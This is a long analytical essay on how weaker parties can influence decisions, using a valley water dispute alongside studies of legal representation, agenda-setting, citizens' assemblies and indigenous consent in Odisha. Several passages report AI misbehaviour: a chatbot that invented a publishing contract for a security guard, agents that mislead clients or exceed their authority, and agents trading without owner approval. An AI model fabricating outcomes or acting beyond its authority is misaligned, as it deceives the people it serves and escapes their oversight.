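Helping someone decide can shift power to the helper. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* reports that people with dementia find decisions easier when others explain things in short phrases, give them time and narrow down the options. But whoever narrows down the options controls which ones the person considers. A helper could reduce that risk by keeping the full list at hand and letting the person, or a second helper, bring back any option the first helper left out.

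### Lawyers in eviction cases

Two trials in Massachusetts tested how much a representative adds to more limited help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, worked with a legal-aid programme that had more applicants than it could take on. They randomly chose which tenants facing eviction in a district court would be offered full representation. Nearly all the tenants in both groups had a lawyer's help with the court forms. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

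*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012), by the same researchers, reports no statistically significant effect in a companion trial in a housing court. The trial covered 184 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

A set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy lists several differences between the trials. The district-court programme sought out and screened its clients, and its lawyers were confrontational. The housing-court programme waited for tenants to come forward, and its lawyers tended to broker deals. Housing-court tenants who weren't offered representation could still use a lawyer who was at the court for the day. Any of these differences might explain the different results, and two trials aren't enough to show which ones did.

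The first trial suggests that farmers may need someone to act for them even when they receive good explanations, and the second suggests that not every representative will serve them well.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when AI representatives differ in quality. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an AI agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded with one another on the office messaging system for a week. They made deals without consulting their owners or seeking their approval.

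Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50 per cent chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and people exchanged the goods agreed in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after answering a survey about all four.

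| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either side. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up for the disadvantage with tougher instructions.

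Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings are consistent with this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 70 per cent of all people would prefer it, a sample this small would miss the difference nearly half the time. Some of the 11 who preferred the weaker agent's result may have judged correctly, because getting the right lamp for $3 too much can be better than getting the wrong one cheaply.

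The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading spare belongings with colleagues, and three of the four markets were hypothetical. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend leaving out human sign-off in real use. Because Anthropic sells both models, results from other researchers are useful. In simulated consumer sales, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 per cent more when the seller had a strong one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that stronger models from the same developer won a larger share of the gains, largely by holding out longer. It also found that capability alone didn't decide who won between models from different developers.

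### Choosing an AI representative

The farmers could ask for a guaranteed minimum quality of representation. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that capable AI agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and consultants. A guaranteed minimum might not be enough for the farmers, since what they get depends partly on how good the authority's negotiator is. The authority could instead pay for them to use an equally good negotiator. If that negotiator is a copy of the authority's own system, the farmers still need a different system to check the authority's forecasts.

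A good agent also needs access. Pattison and colleagues point out that online platforms can block or degrade people's agents, often in secret, and argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Likewise, the authority should have to let the farmers' agent take part in the discussions and give it the same documents it gives its own agent.

Disclosure would help if it told the farmers something they could use. A model's name means little to most people. Test results would be more useful, such as that in a hundred practice negotiations against the authority's system, one agent got an average of 44 per cent for clients who wanted 40, while a cheaper one got 57.

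AI representatives have an advantage over human ones because an auditor can rerun the same negotiation with a different agent and compare the results, much as Project Deal did. Nobody can rerun an eviction case with a better lawyer. The farmers could judge an agent by what it gets for them without following its arguments, which avoids part of the adviser regress. They should choose the auditor and tell it how to score the outcomes, or it may reward deals they don't want.

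An audit should also check conduct, since Pan and colleagues found that agents could mislead their clients without affecting the payout. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents against specific duties because users in field trials didn't notice differences in quality that affected prices. It gives the simulated client fixed rules so that testers can tell whether an agent exceeded its authority.

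Some decisions should stay with the farmers whatever the result of the audit. People already seem more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people a choice of AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, all built to match their values in some way. Participants turned down all the advisers 12 per cent of the time when they would only be consulting one, and 38 per cent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

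The list of reserved decisions should be short, because people who have to approve everything may stop checking what they approve, as some Claude Code users seem to do. The farmers could let their agent settle meter readings and delivery dates without asking them. They should reserve decisions about any permanent canal, any diversion outside the mandate, and any change to the mandate.

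## Proposing alternatives that can be adopted

The farmers may have good advice and know that they want 40 per cent, yet never get to vote for it, because only the authority can write proposals.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what a proposer can gain when voters can only accept or reject the proposal. They had in mind local budgets, such as those of American school districts, where officials propose a sum and residents vote on it. If residents vote no, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer, whom they call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. The setter then proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters find no worse than the fallback.

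### Solving the valley example

Suppose the authority makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the river stays at 20 per cent if the farmers refuse.

| Proposal | Farmers' loss if they accept | Their vote | Resulting level | Authority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | Accept | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | Accept | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | Accept | 60 | 20 |
| 61 | 21 | Refuse | 20 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | Refuse | 20 | 60 |

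The authority proposes 60, which leaves the farmers no better off than the present level. (If they refuse whenever they are indifferent, it proposes 59.) The farmers understand the plan and can veto it, but the authority gets the whole benefit.

Now suppose the farmers can amend the proposal before they vote, and the result binds the authority. They change 60 to 40. The authority loses 40 points, which is still better than the 60 it would lose if nothing changed, so it would agree to 40 even if it had a veto. The right to amend shifts 20 points of loss from the farmers to the authority but leaves their combined loss at 40.

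The ratio that measures influence gives an odd result here. Farmers with an ideal of *x* will accept anything up to 2*x* − 20. If their informed preference were 30 instead of 40, the authority's best offer would fall from 60 to 40, so their influence is 20 ÷ 10, or 2. With the right to amend, it would be only 1. The take-it-or-leave-it offer responds so strongly to their preference because the authority proposes the most they will accept, which leaves them no better off than if they had refused.

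The farmers might try holding out. If they refuse 60, they lose nothing and the authority loses 40 points, so they might get 45 if they could convince it that they would refuse anything higher. This can't happen in the model because its voters decide separately and vote only once.

A setter can get approval for something that every voter thinks is excessive. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves the new one even though every voter would have preferred to spend less, because voters can't put a cheaper bridge on the ballot.

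### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good test of the model. State law tied each school district's fallback budget to a figure from 1916, so the fallback varied for reasons that had little to do with what residents wanted in the 1970s. If residents could get the budget they wanted, the fallback shouldn't affect the budget they ended up with.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Where the fallback budget, which applied if voters rejected the proposal, was just below that level, officials proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than where it was just above. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent. Closure was a real threat, since some districts had closed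 their schools for months after failed votes.

Voters also seemed unaware of state grants, which averaged $229 per student. They voted as if the grants didn't exist, so officials could add the money to the budget without cutting local taxes. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent, twice the effect of the threat to close schools.

Repeated refusals did little to change what officials proposed. After voters in 42 Oregon districts rejected the first budget, officials proposed the same sum again in 16, asked for slightly more in three, and cut the sum by more than 2 per cent in only ten. Most of these budgets passed on the second or third vote anyway, perhaps because the prospect of closed schools brought more parents to the polls. Officials learn from a no vote that residents dislike a budget, but not which one they would prefer, and these officials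 seem to have made little use even of that.

Later evidence also fits the model. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon districts could fall back on at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the setter's power to extract large budgets. But when Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined budget votes in 544 New York school districts, they found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

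### The case for restricting amendments

The United States House of Representatives often votes on a committee's bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, even though a majority could insist on an open rule, which allows them. This is puzzling if amending is so valuable, but Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) argue in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* that a majority can gain by restricting itself in this way.

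In one model of a legislature, a committee can spend resources to find out what a policy would do, and the other members can't. If the other members can rewrite the committee's bill, the committee has a reason to hide some of what it learns, because they would use the information to choose the policy they prefer over the one it prefers. It also has less reason to investigate. A closed rule, which bars amendments, gives the committee more control over the result, so it has more reason to investigate and to propose a bill that reflects what it found.

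An extreme numerical example shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose the best level for the farmers is somewhere between 0 and 100, and only the authority knows it. The authority always wants a level that is higher by a fixed amount, up to the maximum of 100. The farmers can either listen to the authority and choose a level themselves, or commit in advance to accept whatever it proposes.

| How much more the authority wants | Farmers' average loss if they choose | Farmers' average loss if they accept its choice |
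|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| 40 points | 25 | 32 |

With a bias of 10, cheap talk conveys only whether the best level is in the bottom 30 points or the top 70, so the farmers do better by letting the authority use everything it knows. With a bias of 40, as in the valley, they do better by ignoring the authority and guessing 50. Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument likewise applies only when the two sides' preferences aren't extremely far apart and expertise isn't too hard to acquire.

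It also matters whether the authority would have investigated anyway. A water authority that plans for several valleys needs its forecasting system whatever these farmers decide. A proposer who knows that others can amend its plan may also work harder to produce one so good that nobody wants to change it.

The case for a closed rule is weaker when the farmers can hear from experts with opposed interests. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that if two committees are biased in opposite directions, a legislature can in principle learn everything the committees know under an open or moderately restrictive rule, whereas a closed rule always loses something.

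Real people don't extract information that well. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) ran a laboratory experiment in which two informed players with opposite biases advised an uninformed one. The group made somewhat better use of information under the closed rule, while outcomes stayed closer to what the uninformed player wanted under the open rule. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the uninformed player did about equally well under both rules.

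A second adviser also helped less than the theory predicted. Players who received two conflicting recommendations tended to freeze and ignore both. If the farmers hear rival proposals, they'll probably need someone to explain why the two differ.

### Rules between open and closed

One counter-proposal is enough for the farmers to get 40 per cent if they know what they want and can put it to a binding vote. Limiting the number of amendments also stops the authority from filling the ballot with plans for 38, 39, 41 and 42 per cent, which could split the farmers' votes and let 60 per cent win.

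They might waste their only counter-proposal on a plan with a technical mistake, so they should be able to correct the plan once after the authority's engineers have commented. The rule could also let them change the diversion level and require the authority to recalculate whatever depends on it, so that they don't end up with 40 per cent of the river in a canal built for 60 per cent.

Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for pay disputes, is another way to limit proposals. Each side submits one figure, and a neutral arbitrator has to pick one of the two. If she could split the difference, the farmers would ask for 0 and the authority for 100. Because she can't, an extreme offer is likely to lose. Suppose both sides know that she thinks 50 is fair and will pick whichever figure is closer to it. Either side can then beat any offer other than 50 by making one closer to 50,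 so both end up offering 50.

If neither side knows what figure she considers fair, their offers stay apart. When that figure is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 70, the farmers' best offer is 50 and the authority's is 70. Either side could raise its chance of winning by moving slightly towards the middle, but it would then win on worse terms, which would cancel the gain.

A more capable party can exploit this. Suppose the authority's system works out that the arbitrator favours 65, while the farmers still think her figure could be anywhere from 50 to 70 and offer 50. The authority can then offer 79, and she has to choose it because it is 14 points from 65 and the farmers' offer is 15. She could avoid this if the rules gave her a third choice, such as a figure from a neutral hydrologist.

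Even when every proposal reaches the ballot, the order of the votes can decide the result. Suppose three equal groups of farmers rank three plans as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper valley | Canal | Reservoir | Pipes |
| Middle valley | Reservoir | Pipes | Canal |
| Lower valley | Pipes | Canal | Reservoir |

Two of three groups prefer the canal to the reservoir, a different two prefer the reservoir to the pipes, and a third pair prefers the pipes to the canal. An authority that wants the canal can hold a vote between the reservoir and the pipes, which the reservoir wins, and then one between the reservoir and the canal, which the canal wins. With a different order, either of the other plans could win. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems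 to be enough to control a group's decision. The farmers should fix the order before anyone knows which plans will be on the ballot, or choose it by lot.

### What a counter-proposal needs

A right to propose alternatives is of little use to people who can't produce one that withstands a technical objection. If the farmers propose only a figure, such as 40 per cent, the authority can reply that its system found no workable plan at that level.

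Less capable participants need access to the planning system and its data so that they can test their own ideas instead of just reading the results for the authority's plan. Their tests should be private, because a log of them would reveal the limit the participants need to keep secret.

They also need help turning an idea into a plan with a budget and a construction schedule. A farmer might know that the river carries far more water in winter than the valley can use, and suggest diverting most of it then and very little in August. An engineer could work out how much storage this would take. Such a plan might give the towns more water and the farmers fuller wells, which no single year-round percentage could do. The agenda-setter model leaves out this benefit of letting the weaker party propose, because it represents the dispute as a choice along one scale.

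The same criteria should apply to every plan. If the authority counts the cost of new pumps against the farmers' plan but leaves the cost of dry wells out of its own, the comparison will favour the authority's plan whatever the system calculates. The farmers should choose some of the criteria, and an independent hydrologist should be able to rerun the comparison.

The proposal also has to be able to affect the decision. The strongest guarantee of this is a binding vote. A weaker one is a duty to reply with reasons, and the reply should state what change would make the proposal acceptable. The farmers could then revise their proposal or challenge a reason that turns out to be false.

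All of this takes the farmers longer than it takes the authority. A planning system might produce a new plan overnight, while the farmers have to fit meetings around milking and harvest. The period for counter-proposals should start when the farmers get access to the data, and restart if the authority changes its plan.

### Two citizens' assemblies

In 2019 the French government asked the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 randomly chosen citizens, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the results "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. The citizens delivered 149 proposals in June 2020 after more than eight months of work, according to CESE, the advisory council that organised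 the convention.

Macron turned down three of the convention's proposals within days. The government then rewrote many of the others for its climate bill. An Assemblée nationale record shows that convention members could speak to the parliamentary committee examining the bill, but they couldn't vote on it. In February 2021 they met and graded the treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10, according to the French news site Natura Sciences.

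Counts of what became law differ. The civil society organisation European Alternatives counted 15 proposals effectively implemented in 2021, about a tenth of the total. LSE's later analysis, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that 20 per cent had been implemented, which would be about 30 proposals, and concluded that the Convention had more effect than people generally assume. Neither figure directly measures the citizens' influence, because the government might have adopted some of the measures anyway. The LSE analysis cites earlier research suggesting that authorities often pick the proposals that already fit their policy.

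The promise gave the members no way to demand an explanation. In May 2021 a member of parliament put a citizen's question about the promise to the minister responsible (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*). She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed that June when the parliamentary term ended.

East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has a permanent system that doesn't depend on such a promise. Under a 2019 decree, a standing council of 24 citizens chooses topics and calls an assembly of randomly selected residents to work on each one. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members. The parliamentary committee and minister responsible must then say what they will do about each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject, and the council monitors what happens afterwards.

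Citizens in East Belgium therefore have some control over the question as well as the answers, whereas the French government set the Convention's question. But the East Belgian parliament can still refuse everything, and a duty to give reasons may produce little more than polite refusals. The two cases are also hard to compare by counting adopted proposals, because a regional parliament can agree to a modest change in local services much more easily than a national government can agree to remake transport and housing.

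In the valley, the authority's duty to reply needs a consequence if it doesn't. A counter-proposal that the authority hasn't answered by the deadline could automatically go on the ballot. The authority would then have a reason to answer, and the farmers wouldn't have to find a politician willing to keep asking.

### AI systems that draft options

AI systems can reduce the work of making a proposal. A group of farmers without a planning department can use an AI system to turn a rough idea into a draft, or to combine several people's suggestions.

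In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments on the Habermas Machine, a system that uses language models to help small groups write a joint statement on a divisive political question. Each member first writes an opinion. The system drafts many possible statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward one with strong predicted support across the group. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators more often than not, and the groups became less divided.

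Everyone may support a statement that is too vague to carry out. If asked to reconcile the farmers and the authority, such a system might write that the valley should "share the river fairly while protecting its wells". Both sides could agree to that, and the authority could still propose 60. It would help the farmers more if the system drafted several complete plans, each with a diversion level and a cost.

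Searching for agreement can also remove options too early. A plan that most farmers dislike at first may be the only one that saves the lower wells, and a tool that ranks drafts by predicted support might drop it before anyone has argued for it. The tool's predictions matter most for people with unusual needs, whose support is probably also the hardest to predict.

The farmers might not notice, because they would never see the missing options, as Boudreaux of RAND warns. A long list of plans wouldn't protect them, since a system could offer two hundred that all assume a new canal. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can have plenty of options and still lack a meaningful choice, because AI systems help determine which futures seem realistic or responsible before anyone chooses. The argument is philosophical and doesn't establish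 how often this happens, but it explains why the farmers should examine how the system defines a "feasible" plan as well as the plans it produces.

An AI system can also suggest options that don't exist. Ji retells the story of a security guard in Guangdong, China, whose chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and gave him a place to meet the agent and sign it. He prepared carefully for the appointment, but the chatbot had made it all up. Farmers allowed only one counter-proposal could similarly waste it on a plausible AI-drafted design for a reservoir on ground that can't hold water. An engineer should check every AI-drafted plan before the farmers submit it.

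To keep the tool from narrowing their options, the farmers can write down their own ideas before they see its drafts. They can also ask a second system, from a different developer, for plans that the first one missed. Anyone should be able to propose an idea to the meeting without going through either system. The farmers should keep the discarded plans, with the reason for dropping each one, so they can return to them if the water level in the wells falls faster than the authority predicted.

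## Refusing, withdrawing and appealing

The farmers may face a plan they don't want even when their own is on the ballot. Five conditions determine whether they can refuse it effectively.

Less capable participants need a recognised right to refuse, so that a court or some other body will treat a plan imposed on them as invalid. They also need a way to refuse that the authority doesn't control, since an authority that runs the meeting and counts the votes can leave a refusal out of the record. They have to be able to refuse before the authority commits itself, because nobody will undo a finished project such as a canal. What happens if they refuse has to be tolerable to them, and the authority must not be able to punish them for refusing.

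### What a veto is worth

When the authority makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and the river stays at 20 per cent if the farmers refuse, the authority gets 60. The same reasoning works for any fallback. If refusing leads to a diversion of *F* per cent and costs the farmers a further *c* points, they lose |40 − *F*| + *c* by refusing. The authority can therefore get

40 + |40 − *F*| + *c*,

up to its own ideal of 80.

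| What happens if the farmers refuse | Their loss from refusing | Level the authority gets |
|---|---|---|
| The river stays at 20 | 20 | 60 |
| The diversion falls to 0 | 40 | 80 |
| The river stays at 20, and refusing costs 10 points | 30 | 70 |
| The diversion rises to 35 | 5 | 45 |

The farmers have the same veto in every row, so the fallback determines how much it helps them. With a fallback of 0, the veto doesn't help them at all, because the authority gets everything it wants.

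The authority gains a point for each point it adds to the farmers' loss from refusing, so it has a reason to make refusal worse for them, perhaps by letting the old irrigation gates rust. But cutting the diversion to 0 would raise the authority's own loss from 60 points to 80, so if it decides what to do only after the farmers refuse, they can expect it not to carry out that threat. They can't expect this if a law or contract has already fixed the fallback at 0.

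The 10 points that the farmers lose by refusing can come from a risk of retaliation. If refusing brings a one-in-twenty chance of losing a lease worth 200 points, they lose 10 points on average, and the authority gets 70. The authority never has to cancel a lease, so its records would show no retaliation. This is domination, because the authority's power affects the farmers without being used. A rule against retaliation has to make them confident that the authority can't cancel their leases, and compensation years later may not achieve that.

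The farmers can also reduce what they lose by refusing, as unions do with strike pay. A fund that covered the farmers' 10 points would bring the outcome back from 70 to 60.

In this model, the farmers never refuse, because the authority knows exactly how much they will accept. Suppose it knows only that they would lose either nothing extra or 10 points by refusing. It can offer 60, which they will accept in both cases, and lose 20 points. Or it can offer 70, losing 10 points if they accept and 60 if they refuse. Offering 70 loses fewer points on average only if the authority is more than 80 per cent sure that the farmers would lose the 10 points by refusing. The farmers therefore have good reason to hide how much a refusal would hurt them, and some real refusals probably happen because the stronger side guessed wrong.

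### Free, prior and informed consent

International law on indigenous peoples has the best-known rules for refusing a much more powerful party. Free, prior and informed consent means that a people agrees to a project without coercion, before it goes ahead, and knowing what it involves. The people decides collectively, through its own institutions.

The older of the two main texts is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a 1989 treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. It requires governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. A government must get their consent before relocating them, but if it can't, it may still move them after a legal procedure, such as a public inquiry.

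The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) has stronger wording, but it isn't a treaty. Article 10 prohibits relocating indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 prohibits storing hazardous materials on their land without it. Article 32 requires states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before approving other projects.

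Governments and indigenous organisations disagree about what "free, prior and informed consent" requires when an indigenous people refuses a project. In a 2018 submission to the UN, Canada's government referred only to an intention to "seek consent". Critics replied that where the right applies, a project may start only if the people consents, and must stop if it withdraws that consent. A UN expert study from the same year supports the critics. It derives consent from self-determination, which includes the freedom to accept or refuse projects.

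In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, denied that the Declaration creates a general veto, but thought that the greater a project's effect on a people, the stronger the case for requiring that people's consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had similarly required consent for large projects with a major impact on a people's territory in *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007).

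In the valley, a duty to seek consent leaves the authority free to divert 80 per cent once the talks have failed. The farmers then lose the full 40 points by refusing, as they do when the fallback is 0. They can still gain from the talks if the authority learns something or would be embarrassed to go ahead, but they control neither.

### The Niyamgiri votes

In 2013, twelve village councils in the Indian state of Odisha voted on whether a mine would violate their rights. The mining company Vedanta wanted bauxite from the Niyamgiri hills, where the Dongria Kondh people live and worship a deity, Niyam Raja. In 2010, India's environment ministry had refused permission to clear the forest, and the state's mining corporation had challenged the refusal in court.

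The Supreme Court's judgment of April 2013, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, sent part of the question to the councils, each made up of all the adults in a village. It relied on India's Forest Rights Act, since India hasn't ratified Convention 169. The councils had three months to consider whether the mine would affect religious rights and any remaining claims to the forest. The environment ministry would then make the final decision "in the light of" the councils' decisions.

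The court also protected the vote by requiring a judge to attend each meeting and certify that neither the company nor either government had influenced it. Bera's *Battle for Niyamgiri* describes one villager addressing the judge for 20 minutes while the judge took notes. Some meetings were tiny, and the fifth village to vote had only 16 adult voters.

All twelve councils rejected the mine. In January 2014 the ministry refused the forest clearance, according to The Hindu's *Posco cleared, Vedanta loses bid for Niyamgiri project* (2014). The mining corporation later challenged the votes, but the Supreme Court rejected its petition, as The Hindu's *Bauxite versus homelands* reports.

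The ministry could formally have approved the mine whatever the village councils decided, although newspapers often say that the court gave the villagers the final say. The councils had more real authority than formal authority, whereas a weaker party usually has less. It is hard to say how much the votes changed, because the ministry had already refused the mine three years earlier, but they probably at least made it much harder for the ministry to reverse that refusal.

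It also helped that the villagers could go on living as before if they refused, giving up little beyond the jobs the mine might have brought. Vedanta could withstand a refusal too, because its nearby refinery could run on ore from elsewhere.

The councils had no control over who voted. Business Today reports that the state government selected 12 of the 112 villages in the hill range, saying that only those 12 were in the mining zone. A member of parliament who attended one of the meetings asked for all 112 to be included. The selection didn't change the result, but it could have decided a closer dispute.

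### Asking again

In September 2026 Vedanta's chairman, Anil Agarwal, asked Odisha's chief minister to reopen the project. Rout's *Tribals vow to oppose renewed mining push in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills* quotes local representatives who said their position hadn't changed since 2013. Agarwal said new council meetings had unanimously approved the mine. The president of the main campaign group against the mine called this claim "a blatant lie". In October police arrested the group's president and a doctor who had worked with the villagers, according to National Herald's *Niyamgiri*.

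National Herald has ties to India's opposition Congress party, and its article relies mostly on opponents of mining. But it points out that, whichever side one believes, judges supervised the 2013 meetings, whereas officials who answer to the state government organise the present ones. Opponents allege that some signatures from recent meetings were forged. A district magistrate has told the high court that he attended the meetings and that they were genuine, but he is one of those officials.

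A developer that can keep asking for consent needs to get it only once. If each request had a 10 per cent chance of success and the developer asked once a year, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting consent within 13 years. Villagers who refuse therefore also need a waiting period before anyone can ask again. They could also insist that consent expires, so that the developer has to keep renewing it.

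### When refusal changed nothing

Three other villages in Odisha refused just as clearly, but their refusal had no effect for almost seven years. Dalmia Cement wanted farmland there to expand a mine. According to The New Indian Express' *SC quashes Odisha's 2021 land acquisition for Dalmia Cement mining project*, the village councils unanimously rejected the acquisition in January 2020. The state still produced a report on the project's social impact in June 2021, dismissed the villagers' objections in October, and declared the acquisition in November.

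The law supported the villagers, because the state had not obtained the consent it needed. Business Standard's *Dalmia Cement case* explains that when land in such areas is acquired for a private company, India's 2013 land acquisition law requires consent from at least 80 per cent of the affected families and, separately, from the village council. The state had neither. A public hearing planned for April 2021 was never held because of Covid-19 restrictions, and the supposedly independent expert group that assessed the impact report included the company's own adviser on land acquisition.

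In 2024 the state's high court upheld the acquisition, treating the council's consent as a matter of procedure. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on 18 November 2026, saying it reduced a legal requirement to "a paper formality". Nitnaware also reports in *‘Not even paper consent’* that the state may start again if it gets both consents and does a proper impact study.

The villagers won, but only because they could keep a lawsuit going for years. The court could cancel the acquisition without having to tear anything down, at least in law. If farmers won a similar case against the authority after seven years of diversion at 80 per cent, their wells might already be dry.

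Sijimali, another hill in Odisha where Vedanta plans a bauxite mine, shows how construction can go ahead before an appeal is decided. *Hill in conflict* (Rout, 2026) describes clashes on 7 April over an access road, in which about 70 people were injured, 58 of them police. Villagers accused the police of breaking down doors and firing on them. The police denied firing and said that protesters had attacked them with axes and swords. Four weeks later the environment ministry gave final clearance for the road, according to Hindustan Times' *Vedanta gets key clearance for Sijimali mine access road in Odisha*. The clearance depends on the outcome of two appeals by local opponents, but the state can build the road in the meantime. If the road is built before a tribunal rules for the opponents, the tribunal will have to decide what to do with it. Automatically pausing construction until the appeals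 are decided would avoid this.

It is also disputed whether India's forest dwellers still have the right to refuse consent before a forest is cleared. Nitnaware reports in *Campaign for Survival and Dignity condemns tribal ministry’s latest stand* that in September 2026 campaigners condemned the tribal affairs ministry for saying it had no role in the matter and no position on it.

### Hold-up and deadlock

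The usual objection to vetoes is that they let a few people block decisions that would benefit almost everyone. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use this veto, and only one session in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III passed any laws. Poland abolished the veto in 1791.

Suppose the authority's canal has to cross ten farms. The canal is worth 100 points to the authority, and each farmer would lose 5, so there are 50 points to share. Each farmer knows that the canal can't go ahead without them. If each holds out for 12, which isn't unusually greedy, the total comes to 120 and the authority gives up on the canal.

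Economists call a related problem hold-up. If the authority spends 30 points on digging and then needs the farmers' approval, the farmers can demand better terms than they could have got before, because the authority can't recover the 30 points. An authority that expects this may never start digging. Holding the vote before the authority spends anything, and making the result binding for a fixed period, protects both sides.

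One reply is to limit the veto's scope. The Declaration does this by reserving its firmest language for relocation and hazardous waste. In the valley, the farmers might have a veto only over permanent works and any level above 50 per cent. The two sides may then dispute what the veto covers. At Sijimali, the state forest department argued that the access road was public infrastructure, not part of the mine, although earlier plans had included a longer version of the road in the mining project. Someone other than the developer should decide such questions.

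A supermajority rule prevents a single holdout from blocking a plan. If each of 50 farmers had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all 50 would agree only about 8 per cent of the time, but at least 80 per cent of them would agree almost always. However, harm often falls on a minority. If the ten farms with lower wells will run dry and the other forty will gain, a plan can reach 80 per cent without any of those ten farmers' votes. To prevent this, the farmers could also require a separate majority among those ten.

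Other replies replace the absolute veto with a delay or an arbitrator. The table shows how far the authority could then push the level if the farmers value each season at 0.9 times the one before.

| What follows a refusal | Level the authority gets |
|---|---|
| The river stays at 20 for good | 60 |
| The river stays at 20 for one season, then goes to 80 | 78 |
| The river stays at 20 for five seasons, then goes to 80 | 72 |
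| An arbitrator sets the level at 50 | 50 |

A suspensive veto can only delay a plan. Britain's House of Lords has one, and can hold up most bills for about a year. If the farmers can delay a plan by one season, that season counts for a tenth of their total and the later seasons for nine-tenths. Refusing loses them 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 points a season on average, so they will accept 78. Delay is more useful to the farmers when their opponent is impatient and lets them bargain, or when they need time to find a mistake in the plan or win over the public.

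With arbitration, the fallback is the level that the arbitrator is expected to choose. The farmers here do better than they would with an absolute veto, because 50 is closer to what they want than 20, but they would do worse with an arbitrator who favoured 70. Under German law, when a works council and an employer can't agree on a matter that needs the council's consent, a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Neither side can block a decision for ever, but the employer can't go ahead alone.

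Compensation replaces the farmers' right to stop the plan with a right to payment. Between 40 and 80, the farmers lose one point for each point the authority gains. If the points measure the same thing for both sides and the authority had to compensate the farmers fully, it would gain nothing by going above 40. In practice, somebody has to set the price, and the payment may cover a dry well but not the end of a family farm. Some people also don't consider what they would lose to be for sale. A Niyamgiri campaigner quoted in National Herald asked, "Why would we give our god up for bauxite mining?"

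Which of these replies works best depends on the decision. Compensation works best for losses that money can replace, such as a few days of road closure. When a loss would be irreversible, the risk of deadlock may be worth accepting, because a deadlocked plan can still go ahead later.

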